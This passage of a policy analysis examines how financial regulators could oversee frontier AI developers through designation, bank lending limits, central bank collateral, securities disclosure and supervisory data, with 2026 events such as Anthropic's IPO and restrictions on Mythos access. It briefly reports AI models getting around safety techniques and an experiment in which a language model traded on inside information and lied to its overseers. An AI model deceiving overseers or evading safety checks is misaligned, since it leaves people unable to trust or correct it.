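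Congress may ignore a recommendation from FSOC. FSOC and the Government Accountability Office have both asked it to close the gap in oversight of credit unions' technology suppliers, and it has not done so. A proposal to regulate some of the country's most valuable companies would get more attention, but it would also be far more contentious.

### The proposal to put activities before companies

On 25 March 2026, two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, FSOC proposed new guidance on how it uses these powers. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) describes it as largely a return to the approach of the first Trump administration, which would lengthen and narrow the path to designation. The draft, in the Federal Register (2026), would replace guidance that FSOC adopted under President Biden in 2023. It has several parts:

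- FSOC would begin with risky activities across the whole market and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a company only if that did not work.
- It would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. Costs include any harm to the company's ability to innovate.
- When its concern was a company's possible failure, it would assess how likely the company was to get into trouble, though it would not have to find that trouble was likely.
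- A "threat" would mean the possibility of severe damage to the wider economy. The 2023 standard is lower: a substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support economic activity.
- Before designating a company, FSOC would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take instead. It would generally expect them to deal with a material risk within 180 days.

The guidance would not bind FSOC, which could depart from it by giving reasons, and would leave its emergency powers alone.

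The draft makes designation harder, but it describes AI risks quite well. FSOC would look for deliberate acts by "state or non-state actors", market shocks, weaknesses in cybersecurity, and critical services that come from a few suppliers and that customers could not quickly replace. These risks include an AI-assisted attack on a payment system and an outage at a developer that several large banks rely on. FSOC could therefore identify the danger easily, but when it asked an existing regulator to act, it would find that none had authority over the developer.

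At FSOC's July meeting, Treasury staff presented the public's comments on the draft guidance, and members said they would keep working on a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). Members also heard from FSOC's AI working group and were briefed on four roundtables it had held with industry. The official account of the September meeting, in Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), covers technological innovation, fraud and banking reforms but does not mention the guidance. There is no public sign that FSOC has finished it since, so the 2023 guidance still applies.

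An audit in July did little to settle which version is better. The inspectors general of the financial agencies set out to judge whether the 2023 guidance was good enough, but CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) reaches no conclusion because FSOC was about to change the guidance. Member agencies told the auditors that the process supported FSOC's work, but this is fairly weak evidence because FSOC did not use the process to designate any company.

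The auditors found that FSOC's committee on designations had not met between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had not selected any company for review and that other committees were monitoring risks. The auditors accepted this and suggested changing the charter so that the committee meets only when it has a company to consider.

The US Chamber of Commerce, asset managers and the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, had asked the Treasury to repeal the 2023 guidance, as American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reported. One of the main objections to designation, which CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) also describes, is that it burdens one company while its competitors sell the same products without the extra costs. FSOC adds that rules for a whole activity make it harder for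 risk to move to less regulated firms, and that existing regulators know their own markets best.

The argument about competitors is especially strong for AI. If FSOC could designate one developer and slow its releases, attackers might wait for another developer's model or download open weights a few months later. A rule covering everyone who releases a model with dangerous hacking abilities would make more sense. But FSOC's approach relies on existing financial regulators to write such a rule, and their rules can cover only the firms they regulate.

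Critics think the approach leaves FSOC unable to act in time. When FSOC proposed a similar policy in 2019, former Treasury secretaries Timothy Geithner and Jack Lew and former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen warned that it would substantially weaken the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. FSOC concedes in the new draft that starting with activities and weighing costs may delay its response to a threat that designation would handle better. It considers the delay acceptable because it expects better analysis and fewer unnecessary burdens.

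The critics have the stronger argument about timing, because nobody can estimate the benefits of preventing a crisis very precisely, and a company can use that uncertainty to challenge a designation. But neither version of the guidance makes much difference to frontier developers while the 85% test remains in place. In 2019 FSOC said it might still designate a company in rare cases, for example if the company's risky activities were outside every financial regulator's authority. That describes a frontier developer well, but FSOC can designate only financial companies.

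The guidance matters more for financial companies exposed to AI. A large hedge fund that trades with AI agents would normally pass the 85% test, as would a private lender that has put billions into data centres. FSOC could designate either without deciding what a language model is, although its proposal would make designation harder.

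## Lending, collateral and disclosure: influence through the money developers raise

Frontier developers need enormous sums to pay for computers, and financial regulators have authority over many of the firms that supply the money. Central banks lend to banks, which lend to developers, data centre owners and the funds that finance them. Supervisors can make those bank loans smaller or more expensive, but they do it to protect banks from borrowers who may not repay. In theory, a central bank could also attach conditions about AI to its own lending. A developer that sells shares to the public, however, owes duties directly to a financial regulator, as Anthropic has since November 2026.

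### Who lends to the AI industry

Large technology companies used to pay for most of their investment from profits. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cites some industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected about half of that, or roughly $500 billion a year, to come from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

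In November 2026, the Bank estimated that AI-related bonds from the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud businesses, would more than double to over $305 billion in 2026. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade credit ratings, as Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported. The $305 billion excludes borrowing by chipmakers and data centre operators.

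Banks' share of the debt is much harder to pin down. Insurers, pension funds and other investors buy most corporate bonds, so the $305 billion does not measure bank lending. A bank can also be exposed in several other ways:

- It lends to a developer, or promises a credit line that the developer can draw on later.
- It lends to a company that owns one data centre, and relies on the rent for repayment.
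- It lends to a private credit fund, which raises money from investors and makes loans but takes no deposits. The fund then lends to the data centre.
- It lends to hedge funds that buy AI companies' shares.

If one developer stopped paying its rent, a bank could lose money at once on three exposures that its records might list separately, as a technology company, a property company and an investment fund. AI companies' need for outside money increasingly links different parts of the markets in this way, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). The ECB also worries about circular financing. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in a developer that spends it on the chipmaker's chips, and those sales would be little evidence of demand from other customers. For now, the ECB judges the quality of euro area banks' loans to be sound.

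Stephen Blyth, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told the Treasury Committee on 14 July that a fall in AI companies' value would now do more damage because more of the AI expansion depends on debt. He was also worried that investors were borrowing much more to buy the companies' shares, through hedge funds and through exchange-traded funds that use borrowing to multiply returns.

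Those funds can automatically make a fall in share prices worse. A fund that promises twice the daily return on AI shares and has $100 million of investors' money holds $200 million of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $20 million, which leaves it with $80 million of investors' money and $180 million of shares. It should now hold only $160 million of shares, so it has to sell $20 million into a falling market. Blyth said that these funds were growing remarkably fast, though hedge funds' borrowing was larger.

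Bailey told the same hearing that investors were pricing every AI company as a winner, though no new technology has ever made winners of every company. In a stress exercise run by the Bank, a fall in AI shares reduced UK growth even though few of the companies are British. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI* that the Bank had added both kinds of borrowing to its list of dangers a week earlier. Bailey also warned about weaknesses in private credit in his August letter to the G20 (FSB, 2026).

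The Bank was nevertheless planning to ease the leverage ratio by 0.2 percentage points. This rule requires banks to hold a minimum amount of capital relative to their total assets, however risky those assets are. Bailey said the Bank would first check whether the change might encourage more borrowing in markets. He would rather deal with that borrowing through rules for markets than for banks.

### Limits on what a bank can lend

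Under international standards, a bank's exposure to one borrower may not exceed 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money. The United States, the EU and the UK have all made versions of this limit binding. Two borrowers count as one if one controls the other or if the failure of one would probably cause the other to fail.

The definition of connected borrowers matters a great deal for AI. Take a bank with $100 billion of Tier 1 capital and three loans:

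- $10 billion to a developer
- $9 billion to the owner of a data centre that the developer rents
- $8 billion to a company that leases chips to the developer

If neither company could survive without the developer, the bank has lent $27 billion to a single group and broken the $25 billion limit. But if the data centre's owner could easily find another tenant, the total is $18 billion and the bank is within the limit.

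The limit applies to each group separately, so the same bank could lend $20 billion to each of five unconnected developers, putting an amount equal to all its capital into one industry. Supervisors can address that concentration in other ways. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that British supervisors set higher capital requirements for individual banks with concentrated risks or poor risk management, so they could set them for AI loans without a new law.

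Authorities can also tighten the limit for a type of borrower. In 2018 France capped its largest banks' exposure to any single large, highly indebted French company at 5% of capital. Britain's Financial Policy Committee can order higher capital requirements for loans on property and within the financial sector, but could only recommend them for loans to technology companies.

Supervisors can set expectations for underwriting, the checks a bank makes before it lends. In 2013 US agencies issued guidance that discouraged banks from financing companies whose debt exceeded six times their annual earnings. A developer that makes no profit would fail that test if it borrowed anything. But the guidance was not binding, and the OCC and FDIC withdrew it in December 2025, partly because lending had moved to less regulated firms.

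In a stress test, a supervisor describes a bad scenario, such as a collapse in AI shares and data centre rents, and works out what each bank would lose. A bank that would end up with too little capital may have to raise more or pay its shareholders less. Stress testing is probably the best of these tools for AI debt, because it can capture losses on developers, property companies and funds together. Its accuracy depends on whether banks know where their money has gone.

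### What a higher capital weight does to a loan

Banks need more capital for riskier loans. Regulators give each type of loan a risk weight, and the bank multiplies the loan amount by that weight before calculating the capital it needs. Under the standard international approach, for example, a loan to a company that exists only to build and run one project normally has a weight of 130% during construction and 100% once the project is running.

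Suppose a bank lends $1 billion to the owner of a finished data centre, and needs capital equal to 13% of its weighted loans. That is the level to which the Bank of England's committee recently lowered its benchmark for UK banks, from 14%. Shareholders want a return of 16% before tax on their money. The bank borrows the rest from depositors and others at 5%. Leaving aside running costs and expected losses, the interest rate at which the bank breaks even depends on the weight:

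| Risk weight | Shareholders' money | Borrowed money | Break-even interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $130 million | $870 million | 6.4% |
| 150% | $195 million | $805 million | 7.1% |
| 450% | $585 million | $415 million | 11.4% |

At a weight of 100%, the shareholders need $20.8 million a year and the lenders need $43.5 million, a total of 6.4% of the loan. Raising the weight to 150% adds about $7 million a year. The data centre's owner might accept the increase, or charge the developer slightly more rent. To add five percentage points to the 6.4%, the supervisor would have to raise the weight to around 450%, which would be extraordinary for a loan that the borrower is repaying on time.

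Well before that, the owner would borrow elsewhere, such as from a private credit fund, which isn't subject to risk weights. The fund could make the whole $1 billion loan with $350 million from its investors and $650 million from the same bank. If the fund's investors take the first losses, the bank's loan to the fund might qualify for a 20% risk weight. The bank would then need $16.9 million of capital instead of $130 million.

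This is partly reasonable, because the investors would have to lose $350 million before the bank lost anything. But the same data centre still gets built, with less bank capital behind it and a lender that supervisors know less about.

### A sound loan to a dangerous developer

These tools bind banks, and supervisors can enforce them with orders and penalties. They don't work as a check on models, because a developer can be a safe borrower and still release a dangerous product.

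Two developers might want the same loan. One tests its models thoroughly but has few customers and no profit. The other has released a model that criminals use to break into banks, but it earns plenty of money and a large cloud company guarantees its debts. A credit officer would prefer the second developer, and so would a supervisor who cared only about repayment. Higher capital requirements for loans to risky borrowers would raise borrowing costs for the careful developer.

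Safety matters to a lender when it affects repayment. A developer could lose customers after an accident, owe huge damages or have to withdraw its main model. Insurance may not help much. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

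A bank could therefore put safety conditions in the loan agreement. For example, it could demand early repayment if the developer released a model without finishing the tests it had promised. A supervisor could ask whether the bank had considered such a condition, or include the forced withdrawal of a leading model in a stress test. Either would make banks think about safety as a financial risk.

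This influence is unlikely to achieve much, because lending also gives a bank reasons to want faster releases. New models bring in revenue, and a developer that delays one for six months may struggle to pay its debts. A supervisor responsible for the bank's soundness could find that a release made the loan safer but increased the danger to other banks. If the loan is secured on a data centre that another developer would rent, the bank has even less reason to care what the current tenant trains there.

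### Conditions on a central bank's own lending

When a central bank lends to a bank, it takes bonds or loans as collateral. It lends less than the collateral is worth, and the difference, called a haircut, protects the central bank if it has to sell the collateral. A central bank that wanted to influence developers could refuse their bonds, apply a larger haircut to them, or charge more to banks that finance the developers.

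Central banks have attached conditions to loans before. From 2014 the ECB offered cheaper long-term loans to banks that lent more to businesses and households, not counting mortgages. The Bank of England had started a similar scheme in 2012. Both central banks wanted banks to lend more when the economy was weak, and neither judged how borrowers ran their businesses.

| Central bank | Legal basis for lending | Room for a condition about AI |
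|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Section 10B of the Federal Reserve Act allows loans to banks "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional Reserve Bank | Section 4 tells Reserve Banks to consider whether banks are using credit for speculation, but also to treat banks fairly |
| ECB | Article 18 of its statute requires "adequate collateral" and lets it set the terms | It must support the EU's general economic policies if this does not endanger price stability, and respect free competition |
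| Bank of England | Mostly its own contracts with banks, within the objectives of the Bank of England Act 1998 | The Treasury sets out each year which economic policies the Bank should support, and could mention AI |

In February 1929 the Federal Reserve Board warned banks that they had no reasonable claim to its loans if they were lending for stock market speculation. Companies and wealthy individuals then lent to the market in the banks' place, and share prices kept rising until that autumn's crash. Congress added the provision on speculation to section 4 in 1933. It would give the Federal Reserve some support if it refused to finance a bank that was lending recklessly against AI shares, but not if it refused because it objected to a developer's safety tests.

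During the pandemic in 2020, the Federal Reserve helped finance ordinary companies, subject to limits on dividends and executive pay that Congress had set in an emergency law. This suggests how the United States could legitimately impose conditions on borrowers' conduct, and why the Federal Reserve would be reluctant to invent its own.

### The ECB's climate adjustments

The closest precedent for favouring some companies over others is the ECB's treatment of climate risk. In July 2022 it announced plans to limit banks' use of assets issued by companies with large carbon footprints as collateral, and eventually to accept only assets issued by companies that met EU sustainability reporting rules. In July 2025 it announced a "climate factor", due to apply to bonds issued by non-financial companies from the second half of 2026.

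The ECB uses the factor to reduce the collateral value of a company's bond. The reduction depends on how much a move to a greener economy could hurt the company's industry, how exposed the company is, and how long the bond has left to run. For example, a bank might normally borrow €90 million against a bond worth €100 million, but only €85 million after the adjustment.

The effect on the company would be tiny. If the bank has to raise the missing €5 million elsewhere at an interest rate half a percentage point higher, it pays an extra €25,000 a year, or 0.025% of the bond's value. A bank with enough government bonds to pledge pays nothing extra. Adjusting collateral protects the central bank quite well but is a very weak way to change what a company does.

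The ECB could probably justify a similar factor for AI bonds if it concluded that they might all lose value together. It has been studying large technology companies' growing presence in the euro bond market. But the haircut would be just as large for a careful developer as for a reckless one with the same finances.

Rewarding AI safety would be harder than rewarding low emissions. The EU treaties require all EU policies to take account of environmental protection, but contain no such clause on AI. Companies can report their carbon emissions in tonnes, whereas there is no agreed unit for the danger a model poses. The ECB would also need evidence that unsafe developers are more likely to default.

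It could avoid some of this by copying its 2022 plan on reporting. It might refuse bonds from a developer that the European Commission had found in breach of the AI Act, so it would not need to judge any model itself. That is the most defensible version, but it would punish only developers that the Commission had already punished with much stronger tools, and it would miss a developer that raised its money by selling shares.

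### Mandate, neutrality and fair access to banking

Legislatures gave unelected central bankers independence to do specific jobs. A central bank that enforced its own views on AI safety through its power to create money would invite elected politicians to assign it other causes or take away its independence. Supporters can reply that financial stability is one of the central bank's jobs and that an AI-enabled attack on payments would threaten it. This is a fair argument for preparing banks for attacks, but a much weaker one for collateral conditions, which would do little to prevent an attack.

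Central banks also try not to decide which industries get credit. The standard reply, familiar from the climate debate, is that market prices are not neutral if a company can leave others to pay for the harm it does. In the earlier example, the developer keeps the revenue from its model while the banks pay for the break-ins. This is a market failure, but a legislature can correct it more precisely than a central bank can, through liability or licensing.

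Conditions on central bank loans are still less attractive because banks care most about these loans in a panic. If a sound bank urgently needs cash and the central bank refuses to lend because the bank has lent to a developer, the refusal could cause the kind of failure the central bank exists to prevent. If banks expect the central bank to waive the condition in a crisis, they have little reason to take it seriously beforehand.

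Current US policy discourages supervisors from steering banks away from lawful businesses. An executive order of August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, directs regulators to act against banks that refuse services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of political objections to its lawful business. The order calls for banks to rely on individual, objective assessments of risk, so a bank can still reject a developer that may not repay. But an examiner who told banks to avoid lawful developers because their models were dangerous to others would be doing roughly what the order is meant to stop.

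The Constitution could also be an obstacle. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue its claim that New York's financial regulator had coerced insurers and banks into cutting ties with it because of its advocacy. An official who pressed banks to drop a developer over its public statements would face a similar claim. Political misuse is a plausible risk. Nolan notes that a federal court found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute, although an appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation in September.

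### The AI Bubble Transparency Act

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Bubble Transparency Act on 11 June 2026 to find out who has lent to whom before deciding how to respond. The bill would require the Office of Financial Research, a part of the Treasury that gathers data on financial risks, to collect figures from banks, insurers, private credit funds and other financial companies. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), the figures would cover shares and debt connected to chipmakers, data centres, cloud companies and model developers. FSOC would publish a report on the findings and recommend action to regulators and Congress.

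The bill places duties on financial companies and government bodies, so a developer would not have to hand over anything. The data could still be very useful to supervisors, who could add up a bank's direct loans to a data centre, its loans to funds and those funds' loans to the same data centre. They could also see whether a proposed capital requirement would simply move lending to another firm.

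The Office of Financial Research can already demand data from financial companies under the Dodd-Frank Act, by subpoena if necessary. In January Warren asked Bessent to have the office demand such data, and the Treasury did not confirm that it would. The bill would therefore mainly force the office to use a power it already has.

The bill's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. They take control in January 2027, and Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, would be in line to chair the committee. The present bill expires with the old Congress, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump could veto it, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. It has a better chance if attached to a spending bill he wants to sign. As chair, Warren could also call Bessent to testify without the president's agreement.

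The bill's sponsors have a strong case for collecting this data, because doing so commits regulators to very little and the AI industry's borrowing is growing much faster than anyone's knowledge of it. The main objection is that some firms would have to trace loans through several layers of funds, a burden that might justify exempting small lenders.

### What a developer owes its shareholders

A developer that sells shares to the American public comes under the SEC's authority even if it has no banking customers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been listed since 2004. Anthropic disclosed on 1 June 2026 that it was preparing to list its shares too, and AP (2026) reported OpenAI's confidential filing about a week later.

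Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October. It raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI has not listed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out listing in 2026, which he called "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of concerns about safety (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026).

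A company cannot sell its shares until its registration statement takes effect, as Anthropic (2026) told investors when it filed. SEC staff read the statement first and can ask for more detail. They judge whether it gives investors the important facts, so a company may sell shares in a very dangerous business if it describes the dangers properly.

The test is whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Courts weigh both the probability and the size of an event that may never happen. A 1% chance of losing $1 trillion in value is an expected loss of $10 billion, so even an unlikely catastrophe can be material to a company as large as Anthropic.

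Anthropic's filing devotes 93 pages to risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic warned that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Nolan reports that the models write a growing share of the company's code and do more of its research, including safety research. They have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, so Anthropic's ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result". These warnings are now public, whereas bank supervisors would have struggled to get such a statement from a developer through any of the routes they control.

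These statements carry considerable liability. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement was false or left out a material fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which implies that it sold about 980 million. If it had hidden a serious safety failure and the price fell to $50 when the truth came out, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or roughly $32 billion. The company could reduce that by proving that part of the fall had other causes. Even so, the sum far exceeds any fine in the EU examples.

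Risk warnings to investors protect a company only while they are accurate. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for reporting no change in its risks after Google had found a flaw that exposed users' data. A developer takes the same legal risk if it keeps saying its models "could" escape its controls after one has done so.

Listed companies must keep reporting after they raise money. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, a company that decides a cybersecurity incident is material has four business days to disclose it. Theft of a frontier model's weights would very probably count as a material incident. The rule might not apply if the developer's model broke into somebody else's network, because it concerns harm to the company's own systems and information. If it didn't apply, the developer would have to disclose the incident only if another duty required it, for example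 because the resulting lawsuits were material.

This gap follows from the purpose of securities law. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic described the risks of AI to its shareholders but not the risks of its products to everyone else. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" and argues that, as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is already committed to weighing the public's interests against its shareholders'. A company could publish such a statement voluntarily, but the SEC would have trouble requiring one, as its experience with climate disclosure shows. It adopted a rule in 2024, faced lawsuits claiming that it had exceeded its authority, and stopped defending the rule a year later.

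The SEC can demand accurate information about a model from a listed developer and penalise it for lying, but cannot order it to retrain or withdraw the model, though the administration has considered an independent vetting body that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal. Disclosure might change developers' behaviour, because executives who must sign a description of their safety testing have a reason to check that it is true. Public shareholders, like lenders, might equally push for faster releases.

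A developer can put off most of these duties by staying private. Investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, and the company was seeking another $30 billion in October, according to *Anthropic files for its IPO* (Primack, 2026). Fraud law also covers these private sales, but OpenAI can choose what to tell its investors as long as it doesn't mislead them, and it doesn't have to tell the public or bank supervisors anything.

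## What supervisors can see: data, access to models and technical skill

A financial regulator can use its powers only if it knows that something is wrong. If the Bank of England doesn't know that six banks use the same model to release payments, it has no reason to recommend the developer for designation or to press the banks to keep a second model ready. Supervisors can make banks tell them a great deal, though many supervisors have not asked. Supervisors know much less about the models themselves, and for that information they depend on what developers choose to share and what other parts of government can find out.

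### What supervisors can insist on knowing

A bank has to answer its examiner's questions about its payment agent. It can hand over contracts, test results, logs and incident reports. But few banks know how the developer trained the model or what the next version will be able to do.

British regulators and the EU's lead overseers can also demand documents from the suppliers they have designated. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the British list, and neither was on the EU's first list. Supervisors have some narrow powers to get information from undesignated developers, such as the OCC's subpoenas in formal investigations, but they usually have to rely on developers to provide it voluntarily.

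| What the supervisor wants to know | Who knows it | Can the supervisor insist? |
|---|---|---|
| Which models a bank uses, and for what | The bank | Yes |
| How many banks would be in trouble if one model failed | Nobody, until someone adds up the banks' answers | Yes, by asking every bank |
| Why a new version handles invoices differently | The developer | Rarely, unless it is a designated supplier |
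| How well an unreleased model can hack | The developer, and anyone it invites to test the model | Generally not |
| Who has tried to use a model against banks | The developer, in part | Generally not |

The Bank of England has had some success with requests. Many of the largest firms in private markets, such as private credit funds, are headquartered abroad, but Benjamin told the Treasury Committee in July that all the major firms had agreed to take part in a Bank exercise. The exercise gave the Bank data on their exposures that it had never had. Randall Kroszner, an external member of the FPC, said firms cooperate with such exercises because they also learn from them, for example which trades have become crowded.

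The Bank could offer developers a similar bargain. A developer that sells through cloud companies may not know how many banks depend on its model, and the Bank could tell it. But a developer has stronger reasons to withhold information about an unreleased model's hacking ability, because that information is a commercial secret and could help attackers. It can also stop cooperating when the information becomes embarrassing, which may be when the supervisor needs it most.

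### How little data most authorities collect

Many supervisors do not collect even the information they could demand. The broadest evidence comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), published in April. Between October 2025 and January 2026 the centre, a research group at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI to them, and 130 central banks and other authorities. About 120 of the authorities answered a question about the data they collect:

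| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How widely firms use AI | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| Markets moving together because of AI | 5% | 37% | 57% |

The second row matters most for oversight of developers, because a regulator cannot sensibly designate a supplier without knowing who depends on it. The centre found that 76% of the financial firms used OpenAI's models, but this figure does not measure dependence, because a firm that drafts emails with ChatGPT counts the same as one that could not pay its customers without it.

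Authorities chose whether to take part in the survey and described their own work. Because they volunteered, the usual margin of error for the 24%, about eight percentage points for a random sample of 120, does not apply. The researchers warn that organisations more engaged in AI may have been more likely to respond. If that is true of authorities, the real share could be lower.

Each authority also counts once, so the ECB has the same weight as the Financial Services Commission of the Turks and Caicos Islands. About 61% of the authorities were from emerging and developing economies. The Bank of England, the FCA and the ECB took part, but no US federal agency did, so the results don't cover the Federal Reserve or the OCC. A few participants were competition or data protection authorities, which have little reason to track trading.

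The survey is therefore good evidence that many authorities lacked data last winter, but it tells us little about the largest ones. It also ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it cannot show how supervisors responded to the announcement. The Bank of England and the FCA have been asking firms about their use of AI, and the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) covers their fourth survey.

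### Whether supervisors would understand what they saw

An examiner also needs enough skill to judge a bank's answers. In an S&P Global article, Fernández, Charnay and colleagues cite the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, which covers 148 supervisors worldwide. ("Suptech" is the technology supervisors use in their own work.) Of these supervisors, 56% reported limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovations, and 54% said they lacked sufficient ability to assess or oversee AI tools.

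Supervisors also use AI less than the firms they oversee do. Only 2% of supervisors had generative AI in sustained use, while 30% of financial institutions in a separate survey said they had fully deployed it. About 18% of supervisors had a clear AI strategy.

These figures are also self-assessments, and an ambitious authority may rate itself more harshly than a complacent one. Digital Transformation Solutions, one of the two organisations behind the report, runs a technology platform for governments, so it has some interest in supervisors buying more technology. It also contributed to the S&P article.

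In newer figures from Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026), the share of 35 supervisory authorities using AI rose from 24.2% to more than 75% in a year, but their most common use was summarising documents. An examiner can use AI to summarise a bank's 200-page report on its payment agent and still not know whether the bank tested for instructions hidden in invoices. The 54% who doubt their ability to assess AI are therefore a greater worry than low adoption.

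Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, argue that the usual supervisory methods, such as PDF reports, periodic inspections and face-to-face conversations, will be too slow for banks that run on AI. They propose direct links between supervisors' AI systems and those of banks. For example, a supervisor could use such links to test how every bank's trading system would react to a 10% fall in bond prices, without seeing the bank's confidential data. If most of the systems would sell, the supervisor would learn about the herding before it happened.

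This could be very useful if the answers were reliable, but a trading system may act differently in a crisis than its test answers indicated. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves describe an experiment in which a language model traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. Another limitation is that the links would connect supervisors to banks' systems, not to the models a developer is still training.

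### British banks and access to Mythos

Banks wanted Mythos so they could find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. On 16 April Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said that British financial institutions would get it "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

Six weeks later they were still waiting for access. On 29 May Bailey said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but that access had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. He could not explain why the process differed between companies.

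Bailey was describing a decision made elsewhere, and the US government may not have been the only cause of the restrictions. EMARKETER's *OpenAI moves into UK banks as Anthropic restricts access to Mythos* attributes them to Anthropic's own concern about misuse. OpenAI gave wider access to GPT-5.5, which Bailey described in July as another step change in hacking ability.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported. The order applied both inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

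The restriction lasted less than three weeks. The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, then lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

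British banks did not get the model immediately after the controls were lifted. According to Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, very few banks in Britain had Mythos in mid-July, and most of them were the UK arms of American lenders. A week earlier, the chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks had said that the big British lenders still had no date for access. Anthropic said it had begun supplying Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States and was coordinating with the US government to expand access.

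The Bank of England could do little about any of this, because it supervises the banks and they already wanted the model. If the Treasury had designated Anthropic, British regulators could have tried ordering it to serve British banks, but in June obeying would have meant breaking American law. Anthropic would almost certainly have followed the US order, because the US government has power over its whole business. The strongest British sanction, a ban on serving financial firms, would have kept the model from the banks that wanted it.

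It is hard to judge how much the delay hurt British banks. Anthropic's partners were already fixing flaws in widely used software, and British banks could install those patches. But the partners would not have checked software that British banks wrote for themselves. Some cybersecurity experts told Reuters that people had exaggerated the danger of Mythos. If they are right, the banks lost less by waiting.

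A sudden cut-off could do more damage to a bank that has built a model into its daily work. A British bank's payment agent running on Fable 5 would have stopped on 12 June, even if the bank had a contractual right to several months' notice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) told companies to assess how far they had integrated such models and what they would need to keep operating. Supervisors can make banks prepare for this, for example by requiring them to have a second model from a developer in another country or to be able to return to manual approval.

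Harriet Rees, the chief information officer of Starling Bank and one of the government's two "AI champions" for finance, wanted Britain to build its own models and work more with developers in countries such as France and China. That would make banks less dependent on the US government, but a Chinese model might cause trouble for a bank with American operations, because US examiners already ask about Chinese technology. The other champion, Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, suggested designating AI companies as critical suppliers. That could give regulators more information, but it would not override a US export order.

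Bailey did not want Anthropic to release Mythos to everyone. He told Parliament that some restriction on access was an important part of managing the risk. But banks in different countries are so closely connected that protecting only American banks would still leave them exposed to failures elsewhere. In a speech on 14 July, he repeated his call for the United States to cooperate more.

### The technical institutes

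The Bank of England relies heavily on two other public bodies for its knowledge of frontier models and the people who might misuse them. The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's science and technology department, tests what the models can do. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provides technical advice, national coordination and intelligence about attackers. The PRA adds what it knows about individual banks.

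They work with the industry through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank co-chairs with UK Finance, the banks' trade association. In May the group brought financial firms together with both institutes to discuss frontier models. In June it published guidance for firms, which the NCSC helped to write.

This is a sensible division of labour. Few people can test a frontier model for hacking ability, and having every regulator compete for them would be wasteful. The institutes can also see threats to the power and telecoms companies that banks depend on.

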